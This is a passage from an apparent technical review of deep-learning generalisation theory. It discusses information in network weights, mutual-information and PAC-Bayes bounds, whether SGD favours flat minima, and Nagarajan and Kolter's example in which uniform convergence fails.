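Here w₀ is the set of weights after an initial period of training, and F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the network's output distribution changes when its weights change. On MNIST, the estimate fell along with test error as the number of hidden units grew, while the Euclidean norm of the weights kept rising. Several norms had failed to track test error in this way. On CIFAR-10, the estimate rose with the share of wrong labels. Among networks trained for the same number of updates, it was lowest at a batch size of 16, which also gave the smallest generalisation gap.

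With entirely random labels, the estimate fell as the training set grew. This fits the theory less well than the other results, because memorising more labels requires more information. Training accuracy also fell, but the network still fitted nearly all the labels. Because w₀ comes from training on the same data, the estimate does not bound the networks' error, though it is useful for comparing them.

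### Xu and Raginsky's bound

A general theorem links mutual information to the generalisation gap. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, proved that, for any training algorithm,

|average gap| ≤ √( 2σ² · I(w;D) / n )

The average is over training sets and the randomness of training. σ limits how widely the loss on one example can fluctuate, and equals half the range if the loss is bounded. For the error rate, σ is ½, so the bound is √(I(w;D)/(2n)). With 50,000 examples and I(w;D) equal to 1,000 nats, the average gap is at most 10 percentage points.

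The proof has three steps:

1. Pair each training set with weights trained on a different, independent one. The average loss of those weights on that set equals their average loss on new data. The average gap, Δ, is therefore the difference in average loss between these independent pairs and the real pairs.
2. I(w;D) is the KL divergence of the distribution of real pairs from that of independent pairs. A standard inequality for KL divergences gives I(w;D) ≥ λΔ − λ²σ²/(2n) for every number λ.
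3. The right-hand side is largest at λ = nΔ/σ², where it equals nΔ²/(2σ²). Solving for Δ gives the bound.

Unlike the VC dimension, I(w;D) depends on the data, the architecture and the training algorithm, so it can differ between true and random labels. The weights of a network that has memorised 50,000 random labels contain at least 115,000 nats of information about the data, which makes the bound on the generalisation gap at least 107 percentage points. This guarantees nothing, since the gap cannot exceed 100 points, but the actual gap is 90 points, so any valid bound must be large in this case.

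The theorem bounds the average gap, and a guarantee for individual runs requires many more examples. Xu and Raginsky show that the gap stays below a with probability at least 1 − δ if n is at least (8σ²/a²)·(I(w;D)/δ + ln(2/δ)). For 1,000 nats, a gap of 10 percentage points and δ = 0.05, this requires about four million examples, compared with 50,000 for the average.

They also considered minimising the training loss plus a multiple of I(w;D), much as Achille and Soatto do. Replacing I(w;D) with a KL divergence from a fixed prior gives the Gibbs posterior, which multiplies the prior by e^(−t·training loss). If losses lie between 0 and 1, its average generalisation gap is at most t/(2n), whatever the number of parameters. At t = 5,000 and n = 50,000 the bound is 5 percentage points, though the training loss at that t may be high.

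### Label noise in the weights

*Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights* (Harutyunyan, Reing and colleagues, 2020) splits I(w;D) into information about the images, I(w;x), and information about the labels given the images, I(w;y|x). With a fixed data source, I(w;y|x) is the memorisation term in Achille and Soatto's decomposition.

They proved that a network cannot fit noisy labels unless its weights contain information about the noise. For k classes,

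expected training errors ≥ ( H(y|x) − I(w;y|x) − Σ H(e_i) ) / ln(k − 1)

where e_i records whether the network gets example i wrong. To recover all the labels from the network's predictions, one needs to know which predictions are wrong, which takes at most Σ H(e_i) nats. One also needs the right label for each error, which takes at most ln(k − 1). If the weights contain too little information about the labels, the errors have to make up the difference. Suppose that 80% of MNIST labels are wrong at random. A network with no label-noise information then gets at least 80% of the training labels wrong on average, and one with 1 bit per example gets at least 40.5% wrong.

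Harutyunyan and colleagues also point out that Xu and Raginsky's bound stops improving as the training set grows if the network fits label noise. If 10% of the labels in a ten-class problem are wrong at random, fitting every label takes about 0.545 nats of information per example. The bound is then at least √(0.545/2), or 52 percentage points, however large n is. They therefore suggest limiting I(w;y|x) first.

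Harutyunyan and colleagues' method, LIMIT, controls the gradients that update the weights, because the weights cannot contain more label information than those gradients supply. A second network predicts each gradient from the image without using its label, and the classifier trains on these predictions. The second network is trained to match the true gradients, which depend on the labels, so it could memorise the labels and pass them on to the classifier. Harutyunyan and colleagues penalised large predicted gradients to prevent this, and found the penalty essential.

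The table compares test accuracy for standard cross-entropy training and for the best of four LIMIT variants. Clothing1M contains a million clothing photographs with naturally occurring label errors.

| Training set | Wrong labels | Cross-entropy | LIMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 80% | 87.2% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | none added | 92.7% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 81.0% | 90.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% | 44.9% | 60.8% |
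| Clothing1M | about 40% | 68.9% | 71.4% |

Choosing the best variant in each row slightly overstates the method's performance, and on Clothing1M an existing noise-robust loss did about as well, with 71.2%. Still, the gains on artificially corrupted labels are large, and they are stronger evidence than a correlation because the experiment changed how much label information could reach the weights. The gain on the original CIFAR-10 labels was only 0.8 points. Memorised label noise can therefore explain poor generalisation from noisy data, but it explains little about why some networks generalise better than others from clean data.

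### An arbitrary constant and infinite information

The log-uniform prior is improper (its total probability is infinite), so the constant C in Achille and Soatto's formula is arbitrary. They acknowledge that this makes their bound on test error vacuous, but argue that a constant does not affect which weights minimise the objective, and that the prior matches the weights of trained networks well.

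Restricting the prior to a finite range gives C a definite value, but does not make the bound useful. Suppose the prior covers magnitudes from 10⁻⁶ to 1, with either sign. A weight with α = 1, whose noise is larger than the weight itself, then contributes about 1.9 nats. At that rate, the 1.4 million weights of the AlexNet in the random-label experiment would contribute about 2.6 million nats, far more than the 115,000 in the labels. Because C also depends on the number of weights, ignoring it makes comparisons between networks of different sizes unreliable.

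*Fast Rate Information-theoretic Bounds on Generalization Errors* (2023) notes that mutual information can be arbitrarily large or infinite for a deterministic algorithm. If training computes a real-valued weight from real-valued data without adding noise, the weight's infinitely many digits can encode unlimited detail about the data. Computers store only finitely many digits, but this does not help much. At 32 bits per weight, the 1.65 million weights of the small Inception network could contain up to 37 million nats of information. With that much information, Xu and Raginsky's bound allows a generalisation gap of about 19, although the largest possible gap is 1.

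*Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (Bu, Zou and Veeravalli, 2019) offers one remedy, which is to replace I(w;D) with the information that the weights contain about each single example. Suppose that an algorithm outputs the average of 100 numbers drawn from a Gaussian. The output contains infinite information about the whole list, because it determines the sum exactly, but only roughly 0.005 nats about any one number, because the other 99 also affect the average. Bounds that use conditional mutual information avoid the infinity in another way.

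### The cost of coding the weights

According to Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, describing the millions of weights in a typical network takes far more information than listing the training labels. This is a serious objection to explaining generalisation by description length, because a network whose weights take more information to describe than the labels could have memorised every label.

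*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* uses a prequential code, which never transmits the weights. The sender transmits the first block of labels, and both sides train the same network on it. The sender then encodes the next block using that network's predictions, and both sides retrain on everything sent so far. They repeat this until all the labels are sent. On MNIST this took 4,100 bits, about 2% of the length of a plain list of labels. A code that transmits the weights, using Hinton and van Camp's method, took six times as many bits. That is still much shorter than the plain list, so the objection does not hold for every network and data set.

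A prequential code is short when a network trained on the earlier blocks predicts the next one well, so the code's length measures generalisation more than it explains it. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) subtracts from this length the number of bits the final network would need to encode the same labels. The difference, called the regret, is the number of extra bits needed because the network has to be learned along the way.

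Codes that transmit the weights need a prior, and *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the choice of prior seems arbitrary. It proves that an asymptotically optimal family of such codes exists for Transformer encoders, a type of network common in language processing. The result is asymptotic and does not determine the right prior for a given network. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) describes defining and measuring the information in weights as an open challenge.

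### The 2019 redefinition

Achille and colleagues responded by making the choice of code an explicit part of the definition. One chooses a "pre-distribution" P over weights before seeing the data, and a family of "post-distributions" Q that may depend on the data. The complexity of the training set D at level β is then

C_β(D; P, Q) = (average training loss under Q) + β · KL(Q‖P)

The information in the weights at level β is KL(Q‖P) for the Q that minimises this sum.

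The new quantity needs only one training set and one trained network. It can be finite even if training is deterministic, because the noise in Q only serves to probe the network. Q describes how far one can disturb the weights before the increase in loss outweighs the saving in description length. Q need not be a Bayesian posterior or match the random variation of SGD.

Older definitions of the information in the weights are special cases of KL(Q‖P). If P is the average of Q over all possible training sets, the expected value of KL(Q‖P) is the mutual information I(w;D), which is still intractable to compute. If P and Q are both Gaussian, KL(Q‖P) depends on the curvature of the loss and can be estimated from the Fisher information matrix.

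Achille and colleagues reply that the important quantity is how the code length of the weights changes with β, not its value at any one β. At a high β, the weights keep only information that greatly reduces the loss. At a lower β, they also keep finer detail, and the resulting curve shows how much each additional nat reduces the loss. A constant in the code length that depends only on P does not affect these changes. However, the PAC-Bayes bound uses the value of KL(Q‖P) itself, so the curve does not restore the missing generalisation guarantee.

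The choice of code has been compared to a choice of unit, but changing the code's distribution P can reverse which of two networks contains more information, which a change of unit cannot do. Suppose that a weight starts at 1 in two networks that tolerate the same noise in it, and that training moves it to 1.1 in one and to 0.5 in the other. If P is a Gaussian centred on the starting value, the weight of 1.1 contains less information. If P is centred on zero, the weight of 0.5 does.

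A small experiment by Achille and colleagues shows how much the choice of P can matter. The task was to estimate the mean of 100 random numbers, using a single parameter that could represent the same mean in several ways. The mutual information was about 4 nats, while the best Gaussian P gave between 4,000 and 5,000. For a loss between 0 and 1 and 100 examples, Xu and Raginsky's formula limits the gap to at most 14 percentage points with 4 nats, but to only about 470 points with 4,500 nats. The version we can compute for a real network may therefore be far too large to guarantee anything, even when the true mutual information is small.

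## How flat minima, low information and SGD are connected

Ordinary training does not include the penalty that Achille and Soatto used to limit the information in the weights. To explain why networks trained without it generalise, they argue that the weights at flat minima contain little information and that SGD favours flat minima. They also argue that a network with little information in its weights learns to ignore irrelevant variation in its inputs.

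### From curvature to information

Their Proposition 4.3 bounds the information at a minimum using the norm of the weights and the curvature of the loss. The information is Ĩ = −½ Σ ln α_i, where α_i is the variance of the noise in the logarithm of weight i, and the arbitrary constant C is left out. For K weights, the derivation has four steps:

1. The noise changes weight w_i by a random amount with variance of about α_i·w_i². Near a minimum this raises the training loss by about ½ Σ α_i·w_i²·H_ii, where H_ii is the curvature along weight i.
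2. Add the penalty β·Ĩ and choose the α_i that minimise the total. Setting the derivative to zero gives α_i = β/(w_i²·H_ii), so a weight tolerates more relative noise if it is small or lies in a flat direction.
3. Substitute this into the formula for Ĩ, which gives Ĩ = ½ Σ (ln w_i² + ln H_ii − ln β).
4. Apply Jensen's inequality, by which an average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average. The sum of ln w_i² is then at most K·ln(‖w‖²/K), and the same holds for the curvatures.

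The result is

Ĩ ≤ ½K·( ln‖w‖² + ln‖H‖_* − ln(K²β) )

The nuclear norm ‖H‖_* is the sum of the absolute values of the Hessian's eigenvalues. At a local minimum, none of the eigenvalues is negative, so the norm equals the trace.

Achille and Soatto omit the factor ½ in step 1, which changes the last term to ln(K²β/2). Their proof ends with that term, but the proposition mistakenly multiplies it by K. For two weights with w_i² = H_ii = 1 and β = 1, the information is 0.69 nats under their convention. The bound in the proof is also 0.69, but the one in the proposition is 0, which is too low.

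Halving either the trace or the squared norm lowers the bound by about 0.35 nats per weight. The product of the two also determined the height of Neyshabur and colleagues' curves of sharpness against divergence. *Towards Efficient LLMs Annealing with Principled Sample Selection* (2026) obtains the same product from a PAC-Bayes bound by combining the sharpness and divergence terms into a single factor.

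For a given norm, then, a flatter minimum has a smaller upper bound on its information. But a minimum with low information need not be flat, as the two-weight network with loss (w₁w₂ − 1)² shows. At both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), w_i²·H_ii equals 2 for each weight, so with β = 1 step 3 gives 0.69 nats for each minimum, even though the second is about fifty times as sharp. Achille and Soatto see no conflict with Dinh and colleagues' rescaling objection, because a sharp minimum can still have low information.

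However, Jensen's inequality loosens the final bound. Moving from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) raises it from 0.69 to 8.52 nats, although the information in step 3 does not change. The formula also fails for very flat directions. As H_ii approaches zero, α_i grows without limit and the weight's contribution to Ĩ falls to minus infinity. Noise that large also invalidates the quadratic approximation in step 1. The proposition can therefore help compare minima of the same network, but it does not establish that any of them has little information in absolute terms.

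### One weight under a Gaussian prior

In their 2019 version, Achille and colleagues avoid the infinite values by using Gaussian distributions P and Q. They choose P before seeing the data, with mean zero and variance λ² for every weight. Q is centred on the trained weights, and its covariance minimises the expected loss plus β·KL(Q‖P).

For a single weight w with curvature H and λ = 1, noise of variance s² raises the loss by ½Hs². The best variance and the resulting information are

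s² = β/(H + β)

KL(Q‖P) = ½( w² + s² − 1 − ln s² )

The table gives the values for β = 0.1.

| Curvature H | Best noise variance | Information if w = 0 | Information if w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.909 | 0.002 nats | 0.50 nats |
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.74 nats | 1.24 nats |
| 100 | 0.001 | 2.95 nats | 3.45 nats |

In the flattest case, the noise is almost as wide as the prior, so the weight's exact value hardly matters and specifying it takes almost no information. In the sharpest case, the weight must be specified to a precision of about 0.03. Moving the weight from 0 to 1 adds 0.5 nats at any curvature, because it moves Q away from the centre of P. Norm and flatness therefore both contribute to a single non-negative quantity, KL(Q‖P).

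Achille and colleagues again omit the factor of ½ from the rise in loss, which has the same effect as halving β. With their convention, the values for w = 0 become 0.008 nats at the lowest curvature and 3.30 at the highest. Their final formula also subtracts 1 for each weight, whereas the KL divergence subtracts ½, so taken literally it would give the flattest weight negative information.

For a whole network, ln s² becomes the logarithm of a determinant that involves the Hessian. Achille and colleagues replace the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix F. The two matrices differ by a term that depends on the network's remaining errors and is close to zero if the network predicts nearly all its training examples correctly. F never has negative eigenvalues, so the formula also applies before training reaches a minimum.

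KL(Q‖P) under this Gaussian code is called the Fisher information in the weights. The Shannon information in the weights is the mutual information I(w;D), which is the minimum, over all choices of P, of the average KL(Q‖P) across datasets. The Fisher information is usually much larger, but it can be computed from a single trained network.

### The argument that SGD favours flat minima

Each SGD step follows the gradient of the full training loss plus noise from the random choice of batch. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference*, model this as a continuous diffusion with learning rate η and batch size b. They prove that if the weights settle into a steady distribution ρ, that distribution minimises

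(average of Φ under ρ) − (η/2b) · (entropy of ρ)

where Φ is a function of the weights that depends on the data and the architecture. The entropy term favours distributions that spread over a large region, which costs little where Φ is flat. If the prior is uniform over a bounded region, the negative entropy equals the KL divergence from that prior, up to a constant. SGD then appears to minimise a loss plus a penalty on information, with the ratio of learning rate to batch size setting the strength of the penalty. Achille and Soatto rely on this result when they claim that ordinary SGD limits the information in the weights.

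However, Φ is generally not the training loss. Chaudhari and Soatto define it as −(η/2b)·ln ρ, so it is by definition low wherever SGD spends most of its time. The result therefore implies little about flat minima of the training loss unless Φ resembles that loss. They prove that the two are equal only if the gradient noise is isotropic (equally strong in every direction). In the networks they measured, the noise was confined to 0.3–2% of the directions in weight space.

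With such uneven noise, the theory predicts that the weights circulate in closed loops instead of settling at a minimum. Chaudhari and Soatto trained a small network on shrunken MNIST images for 100,000 passes through the data and found slow periodic movements of this kind. The theory assumes that a unique steady distribution exists and that the circulating part of the motion does not change it. Their result supports a preference for wide regions of Φ, which need not be wide in the training loss.

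Achille and colleagues give a different argument, based on how long training takes to escape from a minimum. It treats SGD as a physical system whose temperature T is proportional to η/b. For isotropic noise and very small steps, the average escape time is

(2π/|λ_s|) · exp( (G(saddle) − G(minimum)) / T )

where G(w) = loss(w) + (T/2)·ln det F(w) is the free energy. The saddle is the lowest pass leading to another minimum, and λ_s is the negative curvature there. The curvature of the minimum affects the escape time through the factor √(det F(saddle)/det F(minimum)). Suppose that two minima have equally high barriers, but one is 100 times as sharp in four directions. Its determinant is then 10⁸ times as large, and SGD escapes from it 10,000 times sooner.

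The temperature cancels out of this factor, so a smaller batch speeds up escape from sharp and flat minima by the same proportion when their losses and barriers are equal. A smaller batch can still lead to flatter solutions, because differences in loss matter less at a higher temperature and more escapes happen before training ends.

Achille and colleagues acknowledge that the formula does not apply to SGD, whose noise is far from isotropic. They reply that their argument does not need the exact escape time, only a tendency towards flatter minima as the temperature rises. They cite Xie and colleagues, who find the same tendency with anisotropic noise. They also trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10 for 30 passes and found a much smaller trace of F with small batches. But small batches also mean more weight updates in 30 passes, so this comparison has the same weakness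 as Keskar and colleagues' experiment.

### What later work says about the noise

*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) reviews why the escape-time formula fails and what can replace it. For the squared loss, the gradient noise shrinks as the loss falls. Mori and colleagues showed that the escape rate then depends on the logarithm of the loss barrier and on the number of unusually large Hessian eigenvalues. The escape time varies with the learning rate as a power law instead of exponentially. SGD still favours flat minima under this formula.

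The assumption that minima are separate is also doubtful for over-parametrised networks. According to Huang and Deng, the minima of these networks typically form connected valleys with many directions of zero curvature. The determinant in the free energy is zero in these valleys, so the original formula cannot compare points along them.

A more direct reason to expect flat solutions is that the gradient noise tends to be strongest in the directions where the loss curves most. It therefore disturbs the weights more at a sharp minimum than isotropic noise of the same total strength would. Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima*, 2026) tested this in small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The noise covariance was close to proportional to the Fisher matrix, but the constant of proportionality was not the η/b their theory assumed. Huang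 and Deng caution that the usual estimate of the Fisher matrix from training labels can be a poor substitute for the true one.

The learning rate η limits sharpness even without noise. Near a minimum with curvature λ, a gradient step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If λ exceeds 2/η, the distance grows with each step. At a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20. Full-batch gradient descent often increases the sharpness until it reaches this limit, which researchers call the edge of stability. Huang and Deng report that SGD usually stabilises at a lower sharpness for the same learning rate. So SGD can end in a flatter region than full-batch training even if sharpness rises during both.

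### When SGD prefers sharp minima

Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* that SGD has no built-in bias towards flatness, but is biased towards solutions where the gradient varies little from batch to batch. They exactly solve a deep linear network (one without ReLUs) that learns a linear function from noisy labels, a case in which these two biases would lead to different solutions.

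With two layers, the trace of the Hessian is

‖W₂‖_F² · Tr Σ_x + k · Tr(W₁Σ_xW₁ᵀ)

where Σ_x is the covariance of the inputs and k is the number of outputs. The variation in the gradient has almost the same form, except that it weights each output by the amount of noise in its labels. If all outputs are equally noisy, the two quantities are proportional, and SGD selects the flattest of all the solutions. If one output has little label noise, large weights leading to it add little to the gradient's variation but just as much to the sharpness. SGD then accepts a sharper solution.

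Their formula shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a network has to copy two independent inputs of variance 1 to two outputs. With a label-noise variance of 1 on both outputs, SGD reaches a sharpness of 8, the lowest possible. If the noise variance on one output falls to 0.01, the sharpness rises to about 19, and at 0.0001 to about 146. The sharpness grows without limit as that variance approaches zero, even though the solution with sharpness 8 fits the data equally well.

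Xu and colleagues reproduced the pattern in fully connected networks, recurrent networks and transformers. When they switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent, the sharpness stopped rising, which is good evidence that batch noise caused the rise. But the mechanism requires label noise that the network cannot fit. If a network fits every label exactly under the squared loss, the gradient is zero on every example, so there is no batch noise to favour one solution over another. The result therefore shows that SGD does not always favour flat minima, but it leaves open what happens in networks that fit their training sets perfectly.

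Other algorithms find flatter solutions than SGD does. *Flatness-Aware Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2025) describes a method that adds noise designed to penalise the Hessian's trace. On CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 with human labelling errors, a ResNet-34 trained this way had a much smaller Hessian trace and largest eigenvalue than one trained with SGD. So even if SGD favours flat solutions, it can miss much flatter ones.

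### How stable training links Fisher and Shannon information

SGD may lower the Fisher information, but the Shannon information controls generalisation. Achille and colleagues connect the two through the stability of training, meaning how little the final weights change when the training set changes. Let F be the Fisher information matrix and J the matrix of derivatives of the final weights with respect to the training set. In their approximation, the Shannon information rises with the logarithm of det(JᵀFJ). Both a flatter minimum, which reduces F, and more stable training, which reduces J, should therefore lower the Shannon information.

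Suppose a model has a single weight, and one Gaussian number with variance 1 describes its training set. If the final weight is J times this number plus Gaussian noise of variance β/F, the mutual information between the weight and the training set is exactly ½ ln(1 + J²F/β). With F = 100 and β = 0.1, reducing J from 1 to 0.1 lowers the information from 3.45 to 1.20 nats. A sharp minimum can therefore hold little information about the training set if training would reach nearly the same weights from different data.

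The approximation drops the 1 inside the logarithm because it assumes that the weights almost identify which training set produced them. At J = 0.01, it gives −1.15 nats instead of the correct 0.05. That assumption is plausible for a network that has memorised a lot, but much less so for one whose weights contain little information about its training set, which is the case the theory is meant to explain. The derivation also requires that training sets vary continuously and that F changes little when the data do.

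Achille and colleagues tested the connection in a small experiment on estimating a mean, where they could compute both the Fisher and the Shannon information. Among parameter values that represented the same mean, those near zero had a sharper loss. As they reduced the batch size, SGD ended further from this sharp region, and both kinds of information fell. The experiment supports the claim that the two can fall together, even though the Fisher information was about a thousand times as large as the Shannon information.

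They also looked at stability in a convolutional network. After training it on the digits 2 to 9, they trained it to distinguish 0 from 1, then repeated this second stage with one example replaced. Replacing the example moved the final weights only a short distance compared with the width of the minimum. This illustration used a single replacement, so it gives little evidence about how the weights would respond to an entirely new training set.

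### Bounds that use flatness

Existing information-theoretic bounds for SGD do not necessarily improve when minima become flatter. *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines a bound by Wang and Mao that adds imaginary noise to the path of the weights. The noise makes the mutual information finite, but the bound then needs an extra term for the resulting change in loss. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, reducing the batch size lowered the generalisation gap but raised this bound. The bound rose because one of its terms adds up the variance of the gradients along the path, and smaller batches have noisier gradients.

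Peng and colleagues let the imaginary perturbation depend on everything in the training run, including the data and the final weights. This lets them direct it along the flat directions of each solution, where it obscures the most information for the smallest change in loss. Under the new bound, generalisation is better if the weights from repeated training runs differ mainly in flat directions. This resembles the combination of stability and flatness in Achille and colleagues' approximation.

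The new bound followed the measured generalisation gap as batch size and learning rate varied, and exceeded it only slightly. However, its information term was close to zero. Nearly all of the bound came from a penalty that depends on the gradient of the loss over the whole data source, which Peng and colleagues estimated from validation images. They consider this dependence the bound's main limitation. The agreement with the measured gap is therefore weak evidence that information in the weights explains generalisation.

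Ahmed and colleagues address the rescaling objection by measuring curvature relative to the Fisher matrix F, as the trace of F⁻¹H. A smooth change of coordinates that preserves the function leaves this trace unchanged, and they use it in a PAC-Bayes bound. But H and F nearly coincide for a network that fits its data well. If both are computed on the same data, F⁻¹H is close to the identity matrix, and its trace is close to the number of weights at every such minimum. In their experiments the measure followed generalisation better than the ordinary trace, but they used only the diagonal entries of each matrix and added a constant to those of F, so this version is not exactly invariant.

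*Flatness and Generalization* (2026) distinguishes PAC-Bayes bounds from stability-based bounds. SGD with a large learning rate can remain only at sufficiently flat minima, and the aim of the stability approach is to bound the error of all these minima. The paper shows that any such bound becomes vacuous if the permitted Hessian trace is too large. A small learning rate permits sharper minima, so knowing that SGD is stable is not always enough to obtain a non-vacuous bound.

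Some statistical theory favours high curvature over low. *Flatness After All?* (2025) points out that A-optimality, a classical criterion for designing experiments, minimises the trace of the inverse Hessian, which is small when curvature is high and the data therefore determine the parameters precisely.

### Why low information should make a network ignore irrelevant variation

Achille and Soatto call a quantity n a nuisance if it affects the input x but is independent of the label y, such as the lighting in a photograph. Let z be the output of some layer. They assume that z is sufficient, meaning that it keeps all the information in x about the label. They then prove that

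I(z;n) ≤ I(z;x) − I(x;y)

The layer z depends on the label and the nuisance n only through the input, so its information about the two together is at most I(z;x). Because z is sufficient and n is independent of the label, at least I(x;y) of this must be about the label, which leaves at most I(z;x) − I(x;y) for the nuisance. For example, if an image determines which of ten equally likely labels is correct, I(x;y) is 2.30 nats. A sufficient layer that keeps 5 nats about the image can then contain at most 2.70 nats about the lighting or any other nuisance.

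The next step is to show that low information in the weights limits I(z;x). As they showed for a single linear layer, noisier weights transmit less information about the input. That proof assumes uncorrelated inputs without extreme outliers, and outputs that are approximately Gaussian. For several layers, the limit on I(z;x) is the smallest value over the layers of

(number of units) · ( 1 − ½ ln(1 − e^(−α)) )

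where α is the noise level in that layer. This never falls below 1 nat per unit, however noisy the weights are. For a network whose narrowest layer has 100 units, the theorem cannot bring the limit below 100 nats, far above the 2.30 nats needed for the label. It gives a reason to expect less irrelevant information as noise increases, without guaranteeing that little remains.

The test on cluttered MNIST digits agrees with this expectation, since a higher β reduced a layer's information about the added squares. Achille and Soatto estimated that information by training a second network to tell whether a representation and a pattern of squares came from the same image. In a similar experiment with photographs of faces, they trained another network to reconstruct each image from the classifier's representation. As β rose, the reconstructions kept the hair colour and expression, which were relevant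 to the classifier's task, but their backgrounds and hairstyles became increasingly arbitrary. Both experiments used the explicit information penalty, so they do not show that ordinary SGD has the same effect.

Ordinary classifiers pose a problem for the claim, because their last layers often contain enough information to reconstruct the input image. Achille and colleagues respond by defining effective information as the information about the input that remains in the layer's output when the weights carry as much noise as the training loss can tolerate. Lower Fisher information means that the weights tolerate more noise, so less information remains. The result therefore concerns the information that the network's predictions rely on, and the layer itself may retain much more, such as details of the background.

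## Whether the bounds give informative numbers

A bound on a network's error is vacuous if it excludes no possible error rate. No error rate exceeds 100%, so a bound of 130% holds for every network, including one that has memorised random labels. A bound just below 100% is formally non-vacuous but may still be trivial, because random guessing gives an error of 90% with ten equally common classes and 50% with two.

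### Does an explanation need a tight bound?

Dziugaite and Roy argue that an explanation of generalisation needs at least a non-vacuous bound. If a norm-based theorem only guarantees an error below 500% for the norm that SGD reaches, that norm does not explain the network's small error. They accept that a better theorem might still connect the two under the same assumptions.

Other researchers use bounds as measures and check only whether they rise and fall with the error. Neyshabur and colleagues compared capacity measures in this way. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, also treat bounds for modern networks mainly as diagnostics, and mention a concern that optimising bounds numerically makes them tighter but less insightful.

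Whether a bound is tight and whether it helps explain generalisation are separate questions. Li and Xu's complexity measure fell to 48 million as their network grew wider, but at that value, with MNIST's 60,000 training images, their simplified formula allows a gap of about 28 between training and test error, when the largest possible gap is 1. Conversely, a test on held-out images gives a tight bound for almost any network but doesn't explain why the network's error is low.

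Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, list five properties that a generalisation bound should have, and they knew of no bound that had all five. The bound should be small, depend on width and depth in the same way as the generalisation error, apply to the network exactly as SGD left it, increase with the proportion of random labels, and decrease as fast as that error when the training set grows.

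### Norm-based bounds on trained networks

Dziugaite and Roy computed the ℓ1 path-norm bound for a network with 600 hidden units on their two-class version of MNIST. They favoured the bound by starting from weights 400 times smaller than usual, because the usual weights made the bound vacuous before training began, and by choosing the best margin afterwards without correcting the bound for that choice. The bound still became vacuous within a fraction of the first pass through the data, before the training error had dropped appreciably below 50%. The margins grew during training, but the path norm grew faster. Penalising the path norm gave a non-vacuous bound only when the penalty was strong enough to hold the training error at 20–30%, and even then the bound was no better than guessing.

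Norm-based bounds for deeper networks can be much larger. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) computed a recent norm-based bound for a convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The test errors were 0.50% and 5.84%, and the bounds were 3.14 × 10⁸% and 3.80 × 10²¹%. They attribute the size of the bounds to the cross-entropy loss, which keeps increasing the norms.

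### Bounds that grow with the training set

Nagarajan and Kolter found a fault in the bounds that is unrelated to their size. They trained five-layer networks with 1,024 units per layer on MNIST training sets of different sizes, using a batch size of 1. To make the networks comparable, they stopped training each one once 99% of its training examples had a margin of at least 10.

The test error fell as m^−0.43, where m is the number of training examples. But the product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to m, and the distance of the weights from their initial values grew at least as fast as m^0.4. The spectral-norm bounds of Bartlett and colleagues and of Neyshabur and colleagues have both quantities in the numerator and only √m in the denominator, so they grew at least as fast as m^0.68. At these rates, sixteen times as much data reduces the test error by a factor of 3.3 and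 raises the bounds by a factor of at least 6.6.

A bound based on the parameter count at least falls as 1/√m, where m is the training set size, so replacing the count with norms made the dependence on m worse. Measuring distance from a better reference point than the initial weights would probably not help, because when Nagarajan and Kolter trained two networks from the same starting point on independent training sets, the distance between the final weights also grew with m. The problem was less severe with larger batches, so it depends on how the network is trained.

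### An example where uniform convergence fails

These bounds all rely on uniform convergence, which means that, with high probability over the training set, the training error is close to the true error for every function in some class at once. A smaller class can give a tighter bound, and the smallest useful class contains only the functions that the algorithm produces from typical training sets. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that even this class can give a nearly vacuous bound for an algorithm that generalises almost perfectly.

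Their simplest example is a linear classifier. Each input has a signal part, x₁ = 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. It also has a noise part, x₂, made of D independent Gaussian coordinates, with D much larger than m and a squared length of about 32. Starting from zero, one gradient step per example gives the weights w₁ = 2mu for the signal and w₂ = Σ y_i·x₂,i for the noise. Suppose that D = 1,024m. The classifier's scores are then as follows:

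- **A new example.** The signal contributes 4y, and the noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier is wrong about 0.003% of the time.
- **A training example.** Its own noise is part of w₂, which adds about 32y. The total is about 36y, so the classifier is right.
- **A training example with its noise reversed.** Replacing x₂ with −x₂ changes the total to about 4y − 32y = −28y, so the classifier is wrong.

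Let S be the training set and S′ the same set with all the noise reversed. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so S and S′ are equally likely to be drawn. Uniform convergence allows a fraction δ of training sets to be discarded, but the discarded sets must be the same for every classifier. If δ is at most 1/4, at least half of all training sets remain along with their reversed versions. The classifier trained on such an S has a true error near zero and an error of 100% on S′. The bound on the difference between these errors must hold for S′ too, so it must be close to 1.

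A norm-based bound fails here because the length of the weight vector grows as √m, where m is the number of training examples. This growth cancels the √m in the bound's denominator, so more data never improves the bound.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained by ordinary SGD. The two classes lay on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Test error fell as m^−0.5, where m is the number of training points. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, which again gives an equally likely training set. The network misclassified all of these points, even when there were about 60,000. They conjecture that SGD generally finds a decision boundary that is simple on a large scale but has small irregularities around the training points, which rarely affect new data. It is still a conjecture that networks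 trained on photographs behave this way. The result also leaves open whether uniform convergence works for training with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay.

### Which bounds escape the example

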